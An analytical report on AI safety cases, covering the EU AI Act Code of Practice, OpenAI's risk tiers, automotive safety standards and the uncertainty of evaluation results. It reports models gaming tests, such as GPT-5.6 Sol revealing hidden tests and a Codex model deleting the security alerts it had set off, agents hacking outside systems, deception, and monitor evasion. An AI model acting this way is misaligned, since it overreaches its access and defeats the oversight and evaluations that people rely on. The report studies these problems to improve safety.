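The European Union already has some of the regulation that Karnofsky thought if-then commitments would need. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models on the EU market, to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act leaves most of the method open, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security.

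Signing the Code is voluntary. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), its chairs describe the safety chapter as one way of complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must comply by other means, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

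### What a developer has to fix in advance

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework that covers all its models with systemic risk. The framework must define systemic risk tiers, which are predefined levels of risk, for at least four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
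- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, though a developer may add other measures, such as how a model tends to behave. At least one tier for each risk must be one the model has not reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to describe a higher one. For systemic risks outside these four, the developer may use other acceptance criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

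The developer must explain how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must also describe the safeguards and security measures it would need at each tier, though the description need only be high-level. A description such as "refusals, account checks and monitoring" might be enough, although it would give a reviewer little idea of how well those protections must work.

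The developer must also include an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must state its assumptions. The estimate helps with planning, because a developer that expects to reach the next tier in six months should already be building the safeguards for it.

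The developer must apply a safety margin when it compares a model with its acceptance criteria. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after testing, tests underestimating its abilities, and attackers getting around its safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give no figure, but they mention how accurate similar assessments have been in the past as something to consider. A developer should therefore leave a wider margin if users have repeatedly got more out of its earlier models than its testers did.

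### Heron from tier to Model Report

Suppose Heron's developer signs the Code and reuses the earlier branch thresholds as cyber tiers. Tier 1 begins at the medium branch's threshold of 9 short tasks or 1 break-in, and Tier 2 begins at the high branch's threshold of 6 break-ins.

During training, the developer runs quick automated tests at trigger points it chose in its framework, such as a given amount of computing power. If Heron suddenly solves 15 short tasks at one of these points, the developer should test it more thoroughly. Before release, the developer must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable.

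In this assessment, developers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and in ways that at least match how people are expected to use the model. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searches early and can't find qualified ones. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days long enough for most evaluations. Those four weeks are a large part of the time between recent frontier releases, so it helps to prepare the tests and recruit the evaluators before training ends.

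Heron solves 31 short tasks and completes 2 break-ins, which puts it in Tier 1. The tier doesn't determine whether the developer may release it. Suppose the framework's acceptance criterion is that a model may add at most $10 million a year to expected damage from cyberattacks. By the earlier estimate, Heron with its safeguards adds $3 million, which is within the limit, but that estimate rose to $18 million if the safeguards delayed attackers less than expected. A safety margin wide enough to cover that error would make Heron fail, and the developer would have to reduce the risk and assess it again before release. The developer judges whether the margin must cover that error.

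Once the developer decides that the risk is acceptable, it writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the developer must justify the decision in detail, including the safety margins, and explain how it reached the decision. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let the AI Office check, for instance, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because the test software crashed.

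The Model Report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which correspond to the ending conditions of a branch. For Heron, these could include a public method of bypassing its refusals, or a new scaffold that lets it complete a sixth break-in. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". That is too vague for Heron, whose safeguards might need replacing within hours of a working jailbreak. When the developer materially changes the model, for example by adding new tools, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version.

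The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the day of release, and it doesn't have to approve the argument before the model is released. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but must still send an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the justification, the conditions and any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the details of the tests.

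### Reusing an assessment for a similar model

A developer doesn't have to repeat all this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

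The comparison applies to one risk at a time. A new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their behaviour and safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

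Suppose the developer releases Heron Mini, a cheaper model that solves 12 short tasks and completes no break-ins, behind the same safeguards as Heron. For cyber risk, the developer could rely on Heron's assessment and wouldn't need outside evaluators. If Heron Mini also qualified for every other risk, the developer wouldn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report or update the report every six months. It would still have to justify the comparison to the AI Office.

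Heron's successor would probably not qualify, because it would score higher on the benchmarks. The rule therefore saves work mainly on a company's less capable models and does little for flagship releases, where time is shortest.

The third condition also has a weakness because it covers only known differences. A developer that hardly tests a model's behaviour will find few reasons to disqualify it. Lower benchmark scores wouldn't reveal a problem like the dishonesty that reportedly led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

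If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessment it skipped, which is a long time to rely on a comparison that has failed. The separate duty to update a Model Report when its justification is undermined should lead to faster action in serious cases, but the Code sets no firm deadline for that update.

### How OpenAI fills in the tiers

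OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarizes the framework the company keeps under the Code. It also covers a similar California law. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The company defines three tiers for three of the four named dangers.

| Danger | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Offers help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known attack methods | Gives small organisations substantial help, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal |
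| CBRN | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Enables people with basic technical training to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Broadly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection in many kinds of test | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

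The second CBRN tier measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is sensible because a developer that compared each model with the tools already on the market could find that every new model added little, even as the total danger grew.

OpenAI's tiers are harder to measure than the Code seems to require. For each tier, OpenAI sets performance levels in advance on quick proxy tests. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score doesn't show that the model has reached it. OpenAI then considers evidence such as expert red-teaming and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some judgement is unavoidable when tests disagree, but the public version contains no pass marks, so an outsider can't check whether a set of results should put a model in a given tier. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when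 it couldn't rule this out, which is the more cautious approach.

The third tier for loss of control is particularly hard to detect. If monitoring can't reliably show whether a model is evading control, a test may not show it either. A model could reach this tier without its developer knowing, unless the developer relied on indirect signs such as the model's performance on long projects.

OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. The Code allows a developer to replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four it names, and manipulation is one of the four. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That may well be true of coordinated influence campaigns, which are easier to recognise across many accounts than in one model's answers.

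The public document also lacks the expected safeguards for each tier and the estimated dates for reaching higher ones, so customers and outside researchers can't see the information that would be most useful for judging whether OpenAI is preparing early enough. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken the Code, because signatories may publish a summary and give the AI Office the full version.

OpenAI may need to add a fourth cyber tier to meet the Code's requirement for GPT-6 Cyber. In November, the company rated that model "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, a level that closely resembles the description of Tier 3. If the two levels are equivalent, the model has already reached OpenAI's highest cyber tier. A fourth tier would also be useful because a model that only just reaches Tier 3 and a much stronger successor may need different safeguards.

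A smaller difference concerns updates. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-monthly report on one of its most capable models if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. OpenAI's version of this exception mentions only material changes in capabilities. OpenAI might therefore skip the regular update for a model that had become more likely to deceive or had gained access to company databases. It lists some, but not all, changes of this kind as separate reasons for updating.

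### How close the Code comes to a branching argument

The Code supplies several parts of a capability-conditional template. Tiers can serve as entry conditions, and the Model Report contains ending conditions and a record of the decision. The Code's main omission is an outline argument for each tier. Heron's developer must explain in general how its tiers keep risk acceptable, but it doesn't have to explain, before testing, why refusals, account checks and monitoring would be enough at Tier 1. It can leave that explanation until the Model Report, when the model is finished and the launch date is close.

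The developer also decides where the tiers begin and how much risk it will accept. Another company could start Tier 1 at 20 short tasks instead of 9 and treat an identical model as harmless for longer. Both companies would have to justify their choices, but Samwald and colleagues provide no common threshold for comparing them.

A developer that defines its risk tiers beforehand can still adjust its tolerance for risk just before a release, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defining them early prevents this. The Code requires a developer to finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. For a company's first such model, the notification may come during training. But the developer can update its framework later, and the Code sets no minimum period between an update and the next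 release. The developer must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. Moving a tier after seeing a bad score would therefore leave evidence, which is a real deterrent.

The Code already allows a developer to turn its framework into a proper template by drafting the Model Report's justification for each tier when it defines the tiers. The developer could adapt much of the paperwork from METR (2025), a fill-in framework based mainly on the Code, with example wording and headings for risk acceptance, similar models and the expected dates of higher tiers. The developer would still have to write the arguments itself and find a reviewer willing to examine them before training.

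### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, who said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

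All known uses of these powers have been requests for information, the first sent in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and questions about copyright and training data. Misleading answers can lead to a fine, and the AI Office can itself evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient.

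OpenAI and Anthropic came under particular scrutiny because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says these covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and changes to the companies' risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk's overview of 24 November mentions no fine or order against either company.

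It is unclear whether the AI Act applies during testing, when a prepared argument would be most useful. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a signatory could ignore its own risk tiers during testing and face no penalty under the Act unless something went wrong outside the test. It would still breach the Code, which covers development as well as release.

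The AI Office also relies on developers to notice and report their own failures. The Code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the first incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A developer in that position could miss an event that its Model Report lists as invalidating the justification. Civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about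 computing power and test results for itself, according to Uuk's summary of their open letter.

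## Reusable safety arguments in cars and other engineered systems

Car-part suppliers also have to prepare safety arguments before they know all the relevant facts. A supplier may design a braking controller before any carmaker has chosen it, without knowing the car's weight or what other equipment the car will have. The car industry calls a part developed this way a safety element out of context. The concept is part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the international standard for the safety of car electronics. Part 10 gives a whole system, a hardware component and a software component as examples.

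### A braking controller for an unknown car

*Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), from the testing and certification company Intertek, explains that the supplier replaces the missing information with justified assumptions. The supplier derives safety requirements from these assumptions, then designs and tests the part against those requirements.

Suppose a supplier is designing an electronic braking controller (the figures here are invented). The supplier assumes that the car will weigh at most 2,500 kilograms, that the brake pedal's sensor will send a reading every 10 milliseconds, and that a hydraulic link will let the driver brake even if the controller switches off.

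The supplier next considers what could go wrong. For instance, the controller might brake hard on a motorway when nobody has touched the pedal. As *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains, ISO 26262 classifies such an event by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well people could control it. These ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines the safety measures developers must apply. Sudden braking on a motorway could kill people, cars spend a lot of time on motorways, and the driver behind may have no time to react. The supplier therefore assumes ASIL D, the strictest level.

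Engineers turn a broad safety goal into functional requirements and then technical ones, and assign each to a part of the design, as *AD-EYE* (2019) describes. Here the goal is that the car never brakes hard without a request. One technical requirement is that the controller detect a faulty command and switch itself off within 50 milliseconds. The supplier builds the controller, introduces faults to test it, and confirms that it always switches off in time.

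The supplier records its assumptions in a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, defines the manual as a description of the constraints on using the part and the work needed to integrate it. The controller's manual would list the weight limit, the sensor rate, the hydraulic link and the tests for the carmaker to run.

A carmaker that wants to use the controller in a 1,400-kilogram hatchback finds that every assumption holds. It still tests the whole car, because parts that are safe separately may interact badly. Another carmaker wants to use the controller in a 2,300-kilogram electric van with no hydraulic link. The supplier's test results still correctly show that the controller reliably switches itself off, but in the van this would leave the driver without brakes.

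The companies then have to analyse the change. ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety. Supporting processes* sets requirements for change management, among other processes. Engineers look for every requirement that relied on the hydraulic link. They could add a link to the van, add a second controller, or redesign the controller to keep working after a fault. The evidence about switching off no longer helps, but other evidence, such as tests of the controller's memory, may still apply.

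Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* recommends keeping a separate copy of a software component for each vehicle. Each carmaker can then approve changes to its own copy without affecting anyone else's, but the supplier has to fix a shared bug separately in every copy.

The method depends on people noticing and recording their assumptions, and ISO 26262 gives them limited help. Ruiz, Melzi and Kelly (2015) complain in *Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC* that the standard lacks a systematic process for developing such parts. *ATRIUM* (2020) adds that it sets no requirements for engineers' preliminary assumptions about a system's architecture, whereas the aviation standard ARP4754A requires engineers to track the assumptions behind architectural decisions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*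 (2022) proposes checking assumptions with a structured argument, in which the manufacturer shows that it has considered how people will use the product and the supplier shows that it has considered how the manufacturer will integrate the part.

### Patterns with blanks and conditions

Engineers can reuse reasoning as well as parts. An argument pattern is a piece of safety argument with blanks to fill in and stated conditions of use. Tim Kelly and John McDermid proposed such patterns for safety cases in 1997. According to Lee and colleagues, Kelly later sorted them into top-down patterns, bottom-up patterns and general methods of construction.

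A simple pattern might be "System X is acceptably safe in setting Y because its designers have eliminated or controlled every hazard on list Z." In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments, one symbol marks an element with a blank to fill in and another marks a claim that still needs support, so a reviewer can quickly see how much of an argument is missing.

The conditions of use are as important as the blanks. This pattern works only if list Z is close to complete and the hazards don't combine in ways the designers have missed. The braking controller's designers can defend their list because brakes go wrong in a limited number of ways, such as acting too strongly, too weakly, too late or on the wrong wheel. If an AI developer replaced the controller with a general-purpose model, the sentence would still read well, but the developer would have much more trouble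 showing that the list was complete.

In 2021, Bloomfield and others published templates for autonomous systems. Lee and colleagues describe them as covering requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors and sensors that use machine learning. These sensors are a useful intermediate case because nobody specifies line by line how they will respond to every scene, but their designers know what they are for. If a sensor has to detect pedestrians, its designers can start their hazard list with pedestrians it might miss and objects it might mistake for pedestrians. A frontier model, by contrast, can do thousands of jobs, including some its developer never considered.

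### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement.

One part of the software aligned the measuring equipment before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running for a while after lift-off so that staff could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature they used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this, but its engineers kept the function to match Ariane 4.

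The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal speeds early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit. The error shut down the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, the active one, which ran identical software. The main computer then processed the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that it began to break up.

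Engineers had foreseen this type of error. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight-path data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. The code didn't refer to the reasoning, so outside reviewers had little chance of questioning it.

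Shutting down after an error is safe only if something else can do the job. The decision to shut down therefore relied on another assumption, that errors would come from random hardware faults and a healthy backup could take over. Relying on that assumption was the same kind of mistake as using the braking controller in the van.

The Inquiry Board thought every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits, much like a safety manual. A ground test with simulated flight data would also have exposed the error. The project had planned to include the real units in its full simulations but decided in 1992 to replace them with software models. The Board accepted the technical reasons for the change but saw a "definite risk" in assuming the unit's own tests, or its record on Ariane 4, had shown it would work on Ariane 5.

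The Ariane 5 failure shows that reuse can be dangerous, but it isn't strong evidence against the method in ISO 26262, because the rocket's engineers skipped the steps that could have saved it. An AI developer would repeat their mistake if it relied on a classifier's good record with an old model without testing it on the new model's answers. The EU Code's rule for similar models has some of the same risk because the comparison covers only known differences. The Ariane engineers knew the new rocket's planned flight path and could easily have tested against it, but an AI developer that prepares a branch of its safety argument before training has no equivalent data.

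### Applying the method to an AI model

In a capability-conditional template, the safety argument and its safeguards correspond to the braking controller, and the untrained model corresponds to the unknown car. The table applies each step to Heron's medium branch, using the figures from the earlier safeguard example.

| Step | Braking controller | Heron's medium branch |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the use | The car has a hydraulic link | An attacker needs at least 100 answers from Heron |
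| Set requirements | Switch off within 50 milliseconds | Delay an attack by at least 60 days |
| Develop and test | Introduce faults on a test bench | Attack the safeguards on an earlier model |
| Record assumptions | Write a safety manual | Write entry and ending conditions |
| Check assumptions | Compare the manual with the car | Test Heron after training |
| Analyse a failed assumption | Find the requirements that relied on the link | Recalculate the delay and repeat the affected tests |

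Writing down the assumption that attackers need 100 answers lets the developer see which part of the argument has failed if they turn out to need only 25, as with Heron's successor.

The analogy is weakest at the check itself. A carmaker can tell from a drawing whether its van has a hydraulic link, but the developer has to run tests to find out how much help an attacker could get from Heron, and those tests may miss something.

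Another difference is that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but not a system's normal performance. A model that helps someone write malicious code may be working normally, in that it has followed its instructions competently.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, comes closer because it covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard's version of the method to a trajectory planner, the software that chooses a self-driving vehicle's path. Engineers assume how the planner will fit into the vehicle, then derive how often each kind of shortfall may occur. They identify the conditions that trigger shortfalls and record them with the assumptions. The carmaker checks everything in the complete vehicle.

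Developers could describe the limits of AI safeguards in the same way. For example, they could record that a classifier misses more harmful requests when users write in a rare language, and set a maximum acceptable miss rate. This approach helps less with dangerous capabilities. Engineers studying a planner know its one job and look for situations in which it does that job badly, whereas AI testers may not know which harmful tasks to try when looking for ones a model does well.

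The analogy works better once the model exists, with the model as the car part and a customer's product as the car. The developer can state which uses and tools it tested, and the customer can compare these with its plans. The RobotCorp team made a similar comparison when it rejected Google DeepMind's argument as unsuitable for its own use. But Lee and colleagues warn that AI suppliers may update a model when the customer has no control over the change, so a customer also needs a fixed version or advance notice of changes.

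A reusable template works better for some safeguards than for inability arguments. OpenAI's system for halting research jobs relies on every job requesting authorisation, which engineers can check by inspecting the software. An inability argument relies on a limit to what the model can do, which engineers can't check in the same way.

### Four patterns for AI systems

Lee and colleagues designed their patterns for systems whose risks people discover through testing. They drew on a review of 112 studies, in which they found that at most a tenth linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release. Many studies also claimed that a system was no worse than another without establishing how safe the other one was. The patterns respond to these problems:

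- **Discovery-driven evaluation** argues that controls limit where the system operates, that developers have explained and fixed the hazards found so far, and that the remaining rate of harm is below a threshold.
- **Marginal risk without ground truth** argues that the system is at least as safe as an existing one, for use when nobody can say what the correct outputs are.
- **Continuous evolution** argues that a system is still acceptably safe after an update, based on controls over the update process, comparison with the previous version and monitoring.
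- **Threshold comparison** argues that the system meets several numerical limits, with a rule declared in advance for combining the results and a justification for which limit takes priority.

The threshold pattern could improve Heron's selection rule by requiring the developer to justify how it combines the short tasks, break-ins and evasion tests.

The pattern for updates needs more care. It relies partly on the claim that safety benchmarks show no statistically significant decline from the previous version. A small test can miss a real decline, and a series of small declines can add up to a large one. An update could also make a model much better at hacking without changing its score on a safety benchmark that measures refusals. A developer should therefore compare each update with both the previous version and a fixed reference, and repeat the capability tests.

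### A case study with tenders

Lee and colleagues tried out the marginal-risk pattern on a pilot system for evaluating companies' bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently, but in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. The team gave it the bid and the scoring criteria but did not train it on past decisions, because such training could have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

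Lee and colleagues compared the two arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0 per cent for two people and 2.8 per cent for a person and the model. The acceptance limit was 5 per cent. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI-assisted process, with continued monitoring.

The study shows that someone can take a pattern, choose the relevant kinds of argument, fill in the blanks and produce a case that outsiders can criticise. Its evidence for the conclusion is thin. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points, which is less than half a tender out of 200 if the figures represent the share of tenders on which reviewers disagreed. Agreement is also weak evidence of good judgement, since a model and a person who are both impressed by polished writing may agree on the wrong bid. The top claim covers safety and fairness as well as reliability,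 but the only numerical results concern inconsistency.

Lee and colleagues also don't explain why their limit of 5 per cent is acceptable. They define marginal risk as the difference between the two rates, which is minus 0.2 percentage points, but their threshold test compares the AI-assisted rate of 2.8 per cent with the limit. The new process could therefore have an inconsistency rate of 4.9 per cent, over 60 per cent higher than the human rate, and still pass. If they had applied the limit to the difference, a rate of almost 8 per cent would have passed. Neither version fits well with a claim that the new process is at least as reliable as the old one.

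The study provides little evidence about capability-conditional templates because GPT-4o already existed, the team used one pattern with no alternative branches, and the stakes were far lower than those of a cyberattack on a hospital. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that AI test results are hard to verify or reproduce without standard evaluation methods. A selection rule would have the same problem if two teams could follow it correctly and choose different branches.

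### The objection to a fixed form

Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn safety arguments into hard standards, because standards are static and a safety case should change with the system. They would distrust a template that became a set of rules for the same reason. A developer that only had to fill in an approved template might stop asking whether the argument was right. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases "paper safety" when they have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what people already believe.

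They also criticise proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", because they want one safety case to cover a system from the start of development until its retirement. They argue that decisions at different stages affect one another. The same criticism could apply to a template with different branches for research, internal use and release.

A defender of templates can accept much of this. Developers start a template before training, which is earlier than the safety argument starts in much of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise. Feakins and colleagues also hope to develop reusable argument patterns for language models, and suggest that an equivalent of the car industry's ASILs could be valuable for frontier AI. Their example divides the argument about each hazard into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and another developer could easily reuse that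 structure.

The best reply in defence of templates is that flexibility is most dangerous just before a release, when a bad score gives the developer a motive to revise its argument. A template could therefore let the developer add hazards, strengthen safeguards or move the model to a stricter branch once testing starts, but require the reviewer's consent to relax a threshold. The developer and reviewer could still rewrite the whole template for the next model.

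That answers the worry about rigid thresholds better than the worry about development. Suppose two versions of Heron each solve 8 short tasks. One developer removed hacking material from the training data and recorded what happened at each stage. The other trained its version heavily on hacking problems and then tried to suppress the skill. The second version is more likely to recover the skill after a little fine-tuning, yet the selection rule would put both in the low branch. So each branch should require evidence about how the developer trained the model as well as the model's final scores.

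Another weakness may be that Heron's low branch lets the developer stop reducing risk once the model scores below the limit. Feakins and colleagues describe the British regulatory principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Heron's developer could leave out account checks that cost almost nothing because the model solved 8 tasks instead of 9. Requiring cheap safeguards in every branch would fix this, though the developer and reviewer would have to agree on what counts as cheap.

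## Choosing a branch from uncertain evaluation results

The third premise of a capability-conditional template is that the agreed tests identify the right branch for the finished model. These tests can give a false clearance, where a capable model looks weak and the developer makes an incorrect inability argument. They can also give a false alarm, where a weak model looks capable and the developer builds safeguards that the model doesn't need.

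False clearances are usually worse than false alarms, but false alarms cost the developer money and can also harm others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, warned that the company's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work that defends computer systems. A developer that sends every model to the safeguard branch may therefore leave some systems less secure.

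### How much a clear result proves

Suppose that before testing Heron, its developer and reviewer think there is a 30 per cent chance that it is above the threshold at which it could seriously help attackers. Their test catches 90 per cent of models above the threshold and clears 85 per cent of models below it. (All these figures are invented.)

Now imagine 1,000 models like Heron. Of the 300 above the threshold, the test catches 270 and misses 30. Of the 700 below it, the test clears 595 and raises a false alarm about 105. It clears 625 models in total, so the chance that a cleared model is above the threshold is

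P(above | cleared) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 30/625 = 4.8 per cent.

If the test instead puts Heron above the threshold, the chance that it really is above rises to 270 in 375, or 72 per cent.

Both answers depend on the starting estimate. If Heron's predecessor came close to the threshold and the starting estimate is 60 per cent, the same clear result leaves a 15 per cent chance that Heron is above. Clear results therefore become less reassuring as successive models approach the threshold, even if the test stays just as accurate. Before they see any scores, the developer and reviewer should record their starting estimate, which may draw on predictions made before training.

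### What the two errors cost

Whether 4.8 per cent is low enough depends on what each error would cost. In the earlier safeguard example, Heron added $48 million a year to expected damage without safeguards and $3 million with them. If Heron is above the threshold, safeguards prevent $45 million of damage a year. After a clear result, their expected benefit is 4.8 per cent of that, or about $2.2 million a year. The developer should choose the low branch only if the safeguards would cost more than this, counting the inconvenience to legitimate users. If the possible damage were ten times greater, the developer could justify spending up to about $22 million a year on safeguards after the same result.

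The developer pays for most of the safeguards, while hospitals and other victims suffer most of the damage. This gives the developer a reason to favour the low branch, so the reviewer should also agree to the figures used to weigh safeguards against damage.

A safety margin makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. Suppose the developer lowers the highest score that qualifies for the low branch. The test now catches 98 per cent of models above the threshold but clears only 60 per cent of those below it.

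| Out of 1,000 models | Original limit | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold but cleared | 30 | 6 |
| Below the threshold but not cleared | 105 | 280 |
| Chance that a cleared model is above | 4.8% | 1.4% |

The stricter limit changes the outcome only for the 199 models that score between the two limits. Of these, 24 (about 12 per cent) are above the threshold, so safeguards for this group prevent an average of $5.4 million of damage per model each year. The stricter limit is worth using if safeguards cost less than that. If they cost less than about $0.6 million, the developer should build them even for models that meet the stricter limit, which supports the earlier suggestion of putting cheap safeguards in every branch.

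Nobody knows the error rates of a real test this precisely. To measure them, testers would need many models whose true abilities they already knew. The calculation is still useful because it shows what a developer and reviewer disagree about when only one of them finds a clear result reassuring.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from one set of tests. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time.

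Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

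| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the tasks' reliable range |

If a template assigned every model with a time horizon above 40 hours to a stricter branch, Sol would fall outside that branch under METR's usual method but inside it under either alternative. The usual method gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, which according to Transformer is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

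None of the three treatments is right for every purpose. Counting cheats as failures can underestimate a model that would have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Counting them as successes can overestimate its programming skill, although finding the shortcut may take skills useful in a cyberattack. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

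A better rule is to fix the flaw in the test and run it again. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In one simulated attack, the model was supposed to exploit faulty encryption but got the password from a logging service instead. After OpenAI closed that route, the model found the intended flaw. In another exercise, the model used a key it found in a log to delete the security alerts it had set off. After OpenAI fixed this flaw, the model failed. Counting both cheats the same way, whether as successes or failures, would therefore have given the wrong result for one of the exercises. A template should reserve time for such retests. It should also specify the model's instructions in advance, because METR thinks their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

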